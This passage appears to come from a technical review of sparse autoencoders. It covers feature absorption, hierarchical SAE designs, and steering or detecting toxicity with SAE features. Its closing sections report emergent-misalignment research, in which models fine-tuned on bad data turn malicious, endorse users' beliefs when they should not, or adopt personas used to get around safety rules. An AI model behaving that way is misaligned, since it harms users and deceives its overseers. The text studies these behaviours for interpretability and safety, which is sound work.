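The nested loss also allows mild absorption. If the toxicity feature fires at 1 − δ on insults, the first feature's error rises by 0.05δ², while an L1 penalty falls roughly in proportion to δ, so a small enough δ still lowers the total loss. The nested loss also protects against absorption only between groups. The last group contains more than half of the dictionary, and its features all appear in the same term of the loss, so one can absorb another as in an ordinary SAE.

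Matryoshka SAEs can keep broad and narrow features together in real models. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 features had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features kept the broad feature intact and also had features for particular names.

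On Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 40 needed one feature per first letter on average, while an ordinary BatchTopK SAE needed three. The Matryoshka SAE's features also predicted labels better in 35 tasks about professions, sentiment, language, code and news. They seemed to share fewer parts too, since a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in their decoder directions, compared with 55% for ordinary SAEs.

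Reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. When the researchers gave more weight to the full dictionary, the model's predictions improved but absorption got worse, so there seems to be a real trade-off between the two. There was also no clear advantage on models trained to play board games, where researchers know which properties of the board the features should capture.

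### Features with explicit parents

A Matryoshka SAE puts general features first, but it doesn't record which narrow feature belongs under which broad one. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds these links into the SAE. Its features are arranged in layers, and each has at most one parent in an earlier layer and can fire only when that parent fires. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors from the first layer, the first two layers and so on, much as in a Matryoshka SAE. During training, an algorithm regularly takes features that have stopped firing and moves them to parents that fire often or reconstruct their inputs badly.

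If insult is a child of toxicity in such a tree, the insult feature can fire only when the toxicity feature does. This rules out complete absorption between the two, but the link might still be meaningless. Cao and colleagues found a feature for times of day and dates that was active whenever another feature fired on "Republican" or "Democrat". It fired only weakly on those words, but a test that checks whether the parent is active would still count the political feature as its child. Another feature had no clear meaning but fired on about 20% of all tokens, so it looked like a parent of many unrelated features.

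A link between a parent feature and a child feature must therefore meet a second condition. A linear probe trained to detect when the child fires must have a direction similar to the decoder directions of both the child and the parent. The political feature fails this test. The Tree SAE's loss encourages links that pass, but some links in the trained trees still fail.

On GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 features, Tree SAEs roughly matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting and had better reconstructions. They also contained many more pairs that met both conditions. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they weren't copies of each other. The main drawback was a large number of features that never fire, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the rigid structure.

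A tree also has no good place for a concept with two parents. A feature for threats that contain an insult belongs under both "threat" and "insult". If the tree puts it under "insult", someone who collects every feature below "threat" will miss it.

In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) assign three parents to a Gemma-2-2B feature that fires on references to the appellant in a lawsuit: one for phrases about appeals courts, one for forms of the word "appeal" and one for the parties in a case. All three parents fire in 91% of the places where the appellant feature does. The appellant feature fires in 99% of the places where all three parents fire, but in at most 38% of the places where any given parent does.

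The adaptive graph SAE lets a feature have no parent, one parent or several. It evaluates whole sets of parents instead of adding links one by one. It accepts a set only if the set is nearly always active when the child is, the set's combined contribution resembles the child's, and the child improves the reconstruction beyond what its parents supply. Training then alternates between using the links to improve the dictionary and choosing all the links again.

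One step in this cycle reverses absorption directly. Suppose a feature for toxic insults has the direction (t + i)/√2 and fires at √2, while the toxicity feature is silent. The step splits its contribution into a part along the parent's direction and a remainder:

√2 × (t + i)/√2 = 1 × t + 1 × i

The toxicity feature takes over the first part, so its strength rises from 0 to 1, and the child feature keeps only the insult direction. The reconstruction stays the same. When Shen and colleagues applied one such update to a finished SAE, full absorption fell from 39% to 28% and reconstruction barely changed.

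They also compared complete training runs on Gemma-2-2B, using 30,720 features:

| | Absorption | Variance explained | Automated interpretability | Links that passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, with links added afterwards | 51% | 66.8% | 80% | 41% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 13% | 68.0% | 81% | 25% |
| Tree SAE | 5% | 66.3% | 75% | 19% |
| Adaptive graph SAE | 9% | 67.0% | 86% | 70% |

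The three tests were whether a link held up on new text, whether the child added something to its parents, and whether a language model rated the link as meaningful without being told which method produced it. The Tree SAE had the least absorption but also the fewest sound links, so a low absorption score doesn't show that a hierarchy is right. The problem may not apply to trees in general, because 51% of the links passed in another tree-structured SAE from the same comparison.

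The graph SAE's lead is probably smaller than it looks, because Shen and colleagues designed both the method and the comparison, and the first two tests resemble the criteria the method uses to choose its links. By the language model's judgement alone, 77% of the graph SAE's single-parent links were meaningful, compared with 69% of the ordinary SAE's. The gap was wider for links with several parents, at 75% compared with 58%.

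In the final graph, 65% of features had neither parents nor children. Of those with parents, 24% had more than one.

### Penalties on overlapping features

Another approach does without a hierarchy and penalises the overlap between features. Absorption makes a dictionary inconsistent: in one comment the toxicity feature represents the toxicity, and in the next a feature for toxic insults does. An ordinary sparsity penalty looks at one input at a time, so it can't register this. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, add a penalty that looks at a whole batch of inputs. For each feature, they find the one with the most similar decoder direction and add

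ρ² (‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖)

Here ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if that similarity is negative. The norm ‖z₁‖ is the square root of the sum of the first feature's squared strengths over the batch, and ‖z₂‖ is the same for its neighbour.

Take a batch of 100 inputs from the toy example, with 20 toxic comments that contain no insult and 5 toxic insults:

| | Sum of strengths (L1) | Sum of norms | ρ² | Penalty |
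|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 30 | √25 + √5 ≈ 7.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Absorption | 27.1 | √20 + √10 ≈ 7.63 | 0.5 | 3.8 |

Unlike the L1 penalty, which is lower with absorption, the new penalty is lower with separate features. The sum of norms alone wouldn't be enough, because in this example it is lowest when a third of the toxicity strength on insults has moved to the insult feature. The factor ρ² prevents this, since it is above zero whenever the insult feature contains any of the toxicity direction.

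Jin and colleagues trained five SAEs of each type on Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 features and an L0 of 100. The average absorption rate was 0.191 for ordinary BatchTopK SAEs, 0.066 with C2R and 0.036 for Matryoshka SAEs. A simpler method that only pushes decoder directions apart reached 0.082, and its difference from C2R is within the reported uncertainty. The attraction of C2R is that it preserved the model's predictions as well as the ordinary SAE did, and slightly better than the Matryoshka SAE.

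C2R's weakness is that it assumes similar directions are redundant. If a model had separate underlying features for insults, threats and identity attacks, and their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.9, C2R would push the SAE to merge the features or move their directions further apart. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C2R may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar.

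Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, penalises features that are easy to build from shared parts. Levinson trains a meta-SAE alongside the main SAE instead of afterwards, alternating between ten updates of the main SAE and five of the meta-SAE. The penalty on each feature is

exp(−e²/σ²)

where e is the distance between its decoder direction and the meta-SAE's reconstruction of it, and σ² is a constant that sets how quickly the penalty fades. A feature that the meta-SAE can rebuild perfectly gets the full penalty of 1.

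On GPT-2 Large, this reduced the average correlation between the firing of different features by 7.5%. The average fuzzing score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although only 51.6% of the matched features improved. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. Replacing real activations with reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary SAE.

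In one example, the ordinary SAE had a single feature for the word "too", while the jointly trained SAE had one for "too hot" and another for "me too". The split is sensible, but the two new features had lower fuzzing scores (0.68 and 0.17) than the original (0.73).

It is less clear that the penalty helps keep broad features. If many narrow features contain the toxicity direction, the meta-SAE will probably learn that direction. It can then easily rebuild the general toxicity feature too, so that feature would get a high penalty for being widely shared.

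### Features with several dimensions

All of these methods give each feature a single direction, whereas the subspace-aware SAE of Dalili and Mahdavi gives each unit several. Their version for GPT-2 Small has 4,096 groups of six directions. For every input, the encoder computes six numbers per group, keeps the 20 groups in which those numbers are largest overall, and sets the rest to zero. A group counts once toward this limit whether it uses one of its directions or all six, which removes the reason to spread a circle of months over many separate features. A second term in the loss discourages groups from using more dimensions than necessary.

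The group then represents the broad concept, and the position within the group represents the narrow one. For example, a group could fire on toxicity in general, with different positions for insults and threats. There would be no separate insult feature to absorb the broader concept. One actual group fires on days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of the group's space.

To test this arrangement, Dalili and Mahdavi used ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, countries and colours. They picked the group that best detected each family, then trained a linear classifier to identify which member was present from the group's six numbers. The classifier was right 86% of the time, compared with 69% when it used up to six features from the best ordinary alternative. Average absorption within the families was 24%, compared with 46% for the next best method. Absorption rose to 43%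 when the groups had two dimensions instead of six, so most of the benefit depends on the extra dimensions.

The groups can also steer a model. In Mistral-7B, adding a direction from the month group raised the probability of a month as the next word from 6% to 79%. Adding a direction from an unrelated group, or a random direction, never raised it above 9%.

Despite these gains, the grouped SAE recovered less of the model's prediction loss than ordinary SAEs did, 98.7% compared with 99.6 to 99.7%, so the unrecovered part was at least three times as large. Its automated interpretability score was also lower, at 83% compared with 86 to 88%, perhaps because one description has to cover a whole family. The six axes inside a group also have no fixed meaning, because rotating them together doesn't change the loss. Finding insults within a toxicity group would therefore require labelled examples,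 which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What it preserves | What it loses | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | Broad features in the early groups | Some reconstruction accuracy, training time | Gemma-2-2B, small story and board-game models |
| Tree SAE | A parent's activity whenever its child fires | Many features that never fire, second parents | GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B |
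| Adaptive graph SAE | Links to one or several parents | Simplicity, since it must keep choosing links and retraining | Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3.5-2B |
| C2R | Reconstruction, with less absorption | Possibly, distinct features with similar directions | Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3-8B |
| Joint meta-SAE training | Separate senses of a word | Some reconstruction accuracy | GPT-2 Large, tentatively Gemma 2 9B |
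| Subspace-aware SAE | Families of related concepts as one unit | Some reconstruction accuracy, simple descriptions | GPT-2 Small, Mistral-7B |

Absorption rates from different studies can't be ranked against each other, so the useful comparison is with the baseline in the same study. Even for ordinary BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the rates range from 0.19 at an L0 of 100 to about 0.5 at an L0 of 40 or 50.

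By that standard, the Matryoshka SAE has the strongest support. Two of the teams that proposed rival methods also found large reductions in absorption when they used it as a baseline on Gemma-2-2B. But Dalili and Mahdavi found no reduction on GPT-2 Small, where its rate of full first-letter absorption was at least as high as the 21% of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. They also used a higher L0, and nobody has isolated whether the model or the L0 explains the different result.

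### Do the hierarchies match human ones?

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared six types of SAE, none of them their own. They used activations from three vision models, so their results may not carry over to text. For most types, they had to build the hierarchy afterwards. They linked two features as parent and child if the parent was active in at least 90% of the child's firings, with stronger firings counting for more. They then measured whether children were more specific than their parents, whether siblings were similar, and whether parents and children fired together consistently.

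An ordinary TopK SAE did surprisingly well on the first two measures. On the image model CLIP, about a third of its 6,144 features fitted into a hierarchy, and child features were usually more specific than their parents. Splitting can therefore produce a usable hierarchy without special training, although the hierarchy rarely has more than two levels.

Only one type regularly went deeper, a Matryoshka SAE that nests limits on the number of active features instead of dictionary sizes. On CLIP, it had more than 1,100 features at the third level or below, but many were near duplicates. Matryoshka SAEs that nest dictionary sizes, like the one for Gemma-2-2B, were no better than chance at making child features more specific than their parents.

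The least meaningful hierarchy came from an SAE with a hierarchy built into its architecture. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues designed it for cases such as "dog", with corgi and greyhound below it (*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, 2025). The version in the comparison had 361 parents with 16 children each. Parents and children reliably fired together, but many of the children had no coherent meaning. For instance, one parent represented kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either.

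The better hierarchies partly resemble human ones. One put roosters, hens and eggs under chickens, and chickens under birds, but it also put angels under birds, probably because of their wings. Another had a "pool" feature that covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. CLIP learned from captioned images, so it places things close together if they share a word. This finding is useful for studying CLIP, but people wouldn't organise things that way.

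These examples are not a systematic comparison with a human classification. Grandien and colleagues used the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but only to check their measures. The child scored as more specific in 94% of ImageNet's own parent-child pairs, which suggests that the measure works but doesn't show how closely any learned hierarchy matches ImageNet's.

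They also found partial absorption in every type of SAE for which they could build a hierarchy. In many families, the parent's strength fell as the child's rose.

### Does less absorption make features more useful?

On benchmark tasks, one dictionary often seems able to keep broad and narrow features together. One task starts with a profession classifier that has learned a false shortcut from biased data, such as treating "nurse" as "female". Researchers ablate the SAE features for gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. In the other task, they ablate the features for one category and check whether classifiers for other categories still work. Matryoshka SAEs clearly beat six other designs on both. Jin and colleagues found that C2R also beat ordinary SAEs on these tasks and did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs, even though its absorption rate was higher.

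It is hard to say how much of this comes from reduced absorption, because both methods also reduce other kinds of overlap between features. The most direct evidence is a spelling experiment by Shen and colleagues. Ablating the leading feature for each first letter had a 21% larger average effect on the model's score for that letter with their graph SAE than with an ordinary one, and adding the feature had a 14% larger effect. Both effects were larger for 21 of the 26 letters. But first letters are also what the absorption benchmark measures, so this doesn't establish a benefit for concepts like toxicity.

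The lowest absorption rate is not always the best target. When Jin and colleagues applied their penalty to all pairs of features instead of only the nearest neighbours, absorption fell further, but reconstruction got much worse. Developers who chose an SAE by absorption rate alone would pick that version. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* also relies mostly on automated measures, and leaves to future work whether its features help people with practical interpretability tasks.

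## Is toxicity better represented by one feature or by several?

Reducing toxic output is one of the few practical tasks on which researchers have compared narrow features with broader ones. The results depend on what counts as toxic, and people who label text disagree about that.

### One label, several definitions

Perspective API divides toxicity mostly by what a comment does, with separate scores for insults, threats and profanity. *Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) divides it into hate speech, sexual harassment and abusive language, which includes both profanity and threats. Hate speech always attacks a target for a characteristic such as race or religion, while abusive language doesn't need a target. A swear word alone doesn't make a comment abusive, since people also swear when they give compliments.

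An older scheme, OLID, divides offensive tweets by whether they have a target and whether that target is an individual, a group or something else, such as an organisation. This division is closer to features P and Q in the earlier invented example (hostility towards the reader and hostility towards anything else) than to Perspective's labels.

Schemes for labeling toxicity differ greatly in practice. Atil and colleagues ran Perspective on 982 texts, 47% of them toxic by their own labels. Even with the threshold that worked best on separate data, Perspective classified only 50% of the texts correctly. Of the texts it flagged, 48% were toxic, barely more than the 47% that flagging every text would give. Models fine-tuned on the same labeling scheme reached 79% accuracy, so the labels weren't arbitrary. A feature that tracked Perspective's score perfectly would therefore look almost useless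 on this dataset.

The annotators also marked the part of each text that made it toxic. This was typically a single word, but in a third of the texts it was the whole sentence. Features for particular words could cover much of the single-word toxicity but would miss much of the toxicity that depends on a whole sentence. Even after training, the annotators' agreement on toxicity was only 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

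Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, object to labelling texts for toxicity at all. They define toxicity as a property of an event in which an audience interprets a message in a context. The event is toxic if the audience perceives a violation of its norms and this causes stress. A profane message in Chinese is not toxic to a recipient who can't read Chinese, but would become toxic if it reached someone who could. The same slur can be an attack, a sign of solidarity within a group, or a quotation in an appeal against a moderator's decision.

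If they are right, no SAE feature can represent toxicity completely, because a feature's strength depends on the text the model has read and not on how a reader will react. That text may include earlier messages between two friends who insult each other for fun. At best, a feature could track how strongly a text violates the norms of some assumed audience, which is the role Berezin and colleagues give to existing toxicity classifiers. A developer who wants to stop a toxic reply before anyone reads it has to settle for a measure like this anyway.

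### Features with "toxic" in the label

Searching a dictionary for the word "toxicity" is an unreliable way to find the concept. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features, lists one in layer 1 of Gemma-2-9B with the label "references to toxicity and toxic substances". The tokens it promotes most include several forms of "toxic" and "poison", so it seems to concern the word and its chemical sense at least as much as rude comments. It also fires on 0.42% of tokens, about one in 240, far more often than "toxic" or "poison" occurs in ordinary text, so the label probably describes only some of its firings.

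A feature in another model, Gemma-2B-IT, is labeled "derogatory terms used to insult or belittle others" and promotes the words "stupid", "silly", "foolish" and "dumb". Although the label doesn't mention toxicity, someone who wanted to detect toxic comments would do better to start with this feature. However, the label doesn't cover threats, and people often call things silly without insulting anyone.

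### Steering with a narrow and a wide dictionary

Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, provide the most direct evidence on whether splitting makes toxicity harder to control. They tested GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B at two layers each. To find toxic features, they gave each model a sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms and listed the ten features that fired on the most tokens. A second list, of the five features that fired most strongly, gave worse results. They used Neuronpedia's descriptions to discard irrelevant features from the first list, leaving three to eight per layer.

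They tried ablating these features and steering against them. In the simplest form of steering, they changed the activation h at every token to

h′ = h − s m w

where w is the feature's decoder direction, m is the highest strength the feature reached on the SAE's training data, and s is a setting between 0.5 and 2.5. They used the maximum because the average was close to zero, as these features are silent on more than 99.5% of tokens. Steering with many features at once can degrade the text, so they tried the features one at a time and reported the best. Two gentler versions steered only those texts, or only those tokens, on which a toxic feature fired.

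The test used 1,199 difficult prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts collection. Each model continued each prompt for up to 20 tokens, and the Detoxify classifier scored the continuation from 0 to 1. Detoxify's scores correlated at 0.91 with Perspective's on a sample.

| | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in toxicity from ablation | about 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.08 |
| Toxicity with the strongest constant steering | near 0 at layer 5 | 0.11 |
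| Fluency at that setting | almost all text incoherent | about the same as normal |

The result for GPT-2 is less impressive than it looks, because incoherent text is rarely toxic. For Gemma, the reduction seems real. Its accuracy on seven standard benchmarks hardly changed, falling by at most about 2%. When Goyal and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma, it could still explain where a swear word came from and why slurs are harmful, though it sometimes garbled the words themselves.

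Absorption may be one reason why ablation did less than steering, which subtracts the direction everywhere, including where the feature is silent.

Goyal and colleagues then compared two dictionaries for Gemma, one with about 16,000 features and one with about 65,000. When they steered with the best single feature from each, toxicity scores were 0.062 higher with the wider dictionary, averaged across both layers and all steering strengths. They attribute this to feature splitting, since they found the toxic features had fragmented into narrower ones. Steering with the sum of all the toxic directions from the wider dictionary shrank the gap to 0.01, and the text stayed fluent.

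This fits the idea that several narrow features together replace one broad feature, but the scores alone don't establish that splitting caused the gap. For example, a feature in the wider dictionary could have a lower maximum strength m, so the same setting of s would subtract less.

### Does the sum simply push harder?

The repair has a more serious problem, which is that adding directions together makes a longer vector. If n directions have length one and each pair has a cosine similarity of c, their sum has length

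√(n + n(n − 1)c)

For four directions with a cosine similarity of 0.5, this is √10, or about 3.2. The effect grows with the number of features and with their similarity:

| Cosine similarity | 3 features | 4 features | 8 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 7.6 |

Goyal and colleagues multiplied the sum by the average of the features' steering factors (s times m), which doesn't shorten it. If the four features had equal factors, steering with the sum at a setting of 1 would move the activation as far as steering with a single feature at 3.2, which is higher than any setting they tried. Toxicity fell as they steered harder with single features, so the sum's extra length might have closed the gap even if splitting contributed nothing. The text stayed fluent, but this is weak evidence against that explanation because Gemma also mostly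 stayed fluent under strong steering with single features.

Still, the sum could have a real advantage. Suppose toxicity is spread equally over the four features. Subtracting one of them moves the activation by 1 along that feature and by 0.5 along each of the other three, an average of 0.625. Subtracting the full sum moves it by 2.5 along each, which is four times as much. If the sum is first shortened to length one, it moves the activation by 2.5/3.16, or 0.79, along each feature. So the fourfold difference is the product of two effects:

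4 ≈ 3.16 × 1.26

The first factor comes from increasing the strength and the second from covering all four features. In this example, increasing the strength of a single feature would give most of the benefit.

An experiment on a different subject suggests that length can matter this much. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) adds up three directions related to the philosophy of mind and compares the sum with one of them alone. The single direction needed a coefficient of 1,000 to change the size of the activation as much as the sum did at 500. At 1,000 the single feature was no longer inert, and philosophy-of-mind content appeared in 25 of 45 outputs on unrelated prompts. Suppression may be different, because according to the paper, the model substitutes content from the other two features when one is suppressed. If the same happens with toxicity, suppressing one feature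 more strongly would not stop a model from switching from insults to threats.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also provides some support for using groups of features. It reports that steering improves when researchers add features similar to the ones they picked by statistical association.

To settle the question for toxicity, Goyal and colleagues' experiment needs one more condition, in which the summed direction has the same length as the single one. If the gap stayed near 0.01, splitting would be the likely cause of the reduction. If the gap returned to about 0.06, the reduction came mostly from the summed direction's greater strength.

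### One feature trained to carry the label

Instead of searching for a toxicity feature, researchers can reserve one. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, trained an SAE on layer 25 of Llama 3 8B and added a second term to its loss:

reconstruction error + CE(sigmoid(h₀), y)

Here h₀ is the score that the encoder gives the reserved feature, and the sigmoid function turns it into a number between 0 and 1. The label y is the text's toxicity score from Perspective. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the sigmoid's output moves away from y. Every token gets the label of the whole text, so in "You are an idiot", "are" is labeled as toxic as "idiot". Härle and colleagues expect such errors to average out, because "are" is also common in harmless text.

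The reserved feature's strength rose steadily with the toxicity of the text, including on a set of chatbot conversations not used in training. The strength of the best single feature in an ordinary SAE barely changed. Decision trees trained on feature strengths classify a text through a series of yes-or-no tests. The reserved feature reduced the number of nodes these trees needed for an F1 score of 0.9 by up to 98%.

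To steer the model, they multiplied h₀ by a number between −100 and 100. This lowered the toxicity of the model's continuations by about 15% on average and by up to 30% for the most toxic prompts, with little effect on its standard benchmark scores.

The comparison probably exaggerates how widely toxicity is spread across features in an ordinary SAE. Both SAEs could use 2,048 of their 24,576 features on each token, whereas most of the SAEs described so far use 200 or fewer. With so many features active at once, training does little to make any one of them represent a recognisable concept.

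The reserved feature also doesn't show that Llama has a single underlying feature for toxicity. Before the sigmoid, h₀ is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant, so the reserved feature is a linear probe built into an SAE. Suppose the model represents insults, threats and profanity along three perpendicular directions, i, t and p. A probe that points along i + t + p reads 1 for a text with one of these and 2 for a text with two. It would detect toxicity well even though the model has no single toxicity feature.

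The method does show that anyone with labels can train a broad feature, no matter how finely an ordinary dictionary has split the concept. The feature will cover whatever the labels count as part of that concept. Härle and colleagues used Perspective both to train their feature and to score the steered text, so we can't tell from their results whether the feature would satisfy someone who defines toxicity differently. After the Perspective API closes, nobody will be able to score new text in the same way.

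### Detecting toxicity with a few features

The classifier in *Qwen-Scope* uses labels only to choose among the features of a finished SAE. The Qwen team took about 5,000 texts in each of 13 languages, half of them toxic, and used 4,000 per language to pick features. They ranked each feature by

Δ = P(fires | toxic) − P(fires | clean)

and kept the top 1, 2, 5 or 10 at each layer. The classifier flags a text if any of these features fires on any token. It needs no further training, and a moderator can trace each decision to a feature and a word.

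In English, the best layer of each tested model (Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B) gave an F1 score above 0.90 on the remaining 1,000 texts. Adding features beyond the first few made little difference. Using only 10% of the data to choose features preserved about 99% of the performance, averaged over all the languages.

This is good evidence that a toxicity detector doesn't need dozens of narrow features, at least for this dataset. But the top feature may not represent toxicity in general. If most of the toxic texts contain swear words, a feature for swearing would do well and rank near the top by Δ.

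Features chosen on English text worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. The lists of top features for different languages overlapped most in the middle layers and between European languages. Since a feature that recognised only English words would be useless in Russian, the features seem to capture something more general than English vocabulary, but no single set works equally well in every language. For the harder languages, combining the best feature from each of several layers helped.

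When any one feature can trigger an alarm, each extra feature can catch toxic texts that the others miss, but it also adds its own false alarms. This drawback isn't apparent in a balanced test. If four features each fire on 0.5% of clean comments, and rarely on the same ones, together they will flag almost 2% of clean comments.

### An alarm when 1% of comments are toxic

Consider a hypothetical forum with 100,000 comments, of which 1,000 are toxic. One detector uses four narrow features and catches 90% of the toxic comments. Another uses one broad feature, catches 70% of them, and wrongly flags 0.5% of the non-toxic comments.

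| | Four narrow features | One broad feature |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments caught | 900 | 700 |
| False alarms | 1,980 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 31% | 59% |
| F1 score on the forum | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| F1 score if half the comments were toxic | 0.94 | 0.82 |

The narrow features perform better on a balanced test but worse on the forum. A developer who used a benchmark like Qwen-Scope's to choose between the same detectors would pick the one with the lower F1 score in use.

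The published F1 score isn't enough to predict how well the Qwen-Scope classifier would work on this forum. On a balanced test, a detector that catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones has an F1 score of 0.90, and so does one that catches 82% and never flags a clean text. On the forum, only 8% of the texts the first detector flags would be toxic, compared with 100% for the second.

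F1 isn't necessarily the right measure for the forum either. The four narrow features catch 200 more toxic comments but also raise 1,485 more false alarms, about seven for each extra toxic comment caught. That may be a good trade if flagged comments only go to a human moderator and some of the comments that would otherwise be missed are threats of violence, but it probably isn't if the system deletes comments automatically.

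Narrow features are also easier to adjust, because we can remove individual ones, whereas with a broad feature we can only change the threshold. Suppose a profanity feature, which fires on comments such as "That was a damn good concert", wrongly flags 1.1% of clean comments, while the other three features together wrongly flag 0.9%. If it catches only 50 toxic comments that no other feature catches, removing it leaves 850 toxic comments caught and 891 false alarms. This raises the share of flagged comments that are toxic from 31% to 49%.

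However, absorption could make the broad feature's misses more harmful than one would expect from their number, for instance if all 300 missed comments contain the same slur.

### "Toxic persona" features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found a feature that they called a "toxic persona". They were studying emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, becomes malicious in unrelated conversations. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o and compared feature strengths before and after training the model on bad advice. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features that had increased most.

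The feature with the strongest effect fires mostly on quotations from morally questionable characters, and on prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character without rules. Adding it made the original GPT-4o malicious, often in the style of a comic villain, while subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The feature also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison.

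This feature is fairly broad, although its dictionary is extremely wide and also sparse, with only 64 active features per token. A very wide dictionary therefore doesn't always contain only narrow features. But "toxic" means something different here than it does on Perspective. The feature seems to represent a kind of speaker, and its effects include advice to break the law, which can be polite.

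It was also one of ten features that Wang and colleagues focused on because they had the strongest effects. Several of the others concern sarcasm, with separate features for sarcasm in advice, reported speech and fiction. Their directions are more similar than those of random features but clearly not identical. They look like the products of a split, but confirming that would require a comparison with a smaller dictionary.

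The ten features have different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more false statements, while steering with the sarcasm and satire feature did produce false statements. Models trained on different kinds of bad data misbehaved in different ways, and none of these patterns of misbehavior matched the effects of any single feature. One feature was therefore enough to detect that something had gone wrong with a model, but not to describe what had gone wrong.

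The single feature was a surprisingly sensitive warning signal. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. The test detected a problem only when that share reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. However, the feature was not very active in models trained on flawed data written by people, even though some of those models gave slightly malicious and rather incoherent answers. Wang and colleagues doubt that this behavior was the same phenomenon.

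*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) found more features that could steer misalignment than earlier work had. It chose candidates by estimating how much each feature contributed to a bad answer, instead of how much its activity had changed. The strongest was a feature for provocative, extreme language, which raised misalignment by 53%. The same feature was also the strongest at making a model endorse a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. The number of features that seem to control a behavior, and which one ranks first, therefore depend partly on how researchers search for them.

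Some of the relevant features aren't toxic, so a search limited to features that fire on toxic text would miss them. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes features that become less active after training on bad advice. Restoring the strongest of these, which is most active at the start of the assistant's replies, brought misalignment below 1% in every model tested without making the text incoherent. However, subtracting such features from a normal model often did little to make it malicious.

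*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in four open-weight models. Training on bad data strengthened features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and characters used to get around safety rules, and weakened features for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models back almost to normal.

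### Choosing by purpose

An auditor who wants to know which kinds of toxicity a model represents needs several features, because a single one can't separate illegal advice from false statements, or threats from swearing. She should start from a written list of categories and look for features for each, in every relevant language. The list shouldn't come from the autoencoder's dictionary, because it would then leave out any category that has no feature.

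For detection, a broad feature is a sensible starting point, and a developer can build one from labeled data if none exists. The developer can then add narrow features one at a time, counting how many more toxic comments and false alarms each one adds on data with a realistic share of toxic comments. A feature for a slur that the broad feature misses might be worth adding even if it catches few comments, while a feature for profanity might not be.

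It is least clear whether one feature or several works better for steering. A single feature can greatly increase or reduce toxicity, and nobody has shown that steering with a group of toxic features works better than steering with one of them at the same overall strength. A feature that detects toxicity well may also be the wrong one to steer with. In *Redefining Experts*, Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues argue that the parts of a model that recognise toxic text differ from those that produce it, and that suppressing both damages the model's use of language. They instead weakened directions in the final layer, which determines the next word, and report 58% less toxicity with only a small loss of fluency.

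A developer should measure the effect of steering separately for each kind of toxicity, whichever features she uses. If 80% of a model's toxic replies are profanity and 20% are threats, an intervention that removes half of the profanity and none of the threats lowers the total by 40%. Goyal and colleagues used a list of profane and derogatory terms to choose their features and reported average toxicity, so we can't tell from their results whether threats became less common.

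## Do finer features beat simpler methods at detecting and changing a concept?

A developer with enough labeled comments to pick out a toxicity feature could use the same comments to train a linear probe, without an SAE. She could also subtract the model's average activation on clean comments from its average on toxic ones and use the resulting direction, which researchers call difference of averages. To change what the model writes, she could instruct it not to insult anyone, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples. Training an SAE takes far more compute than training a probe, so an SAE ought to offer something that these methods don't.

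Splitting puts an SAE at a disadvantage in some comparisons but not in others. Most of the detection results below use AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a random example of the concept than to a random text without it, with ties counting as half. If a feature never fires wrongly and fires with equal strength on a share s of the examples, then

AUC = s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2

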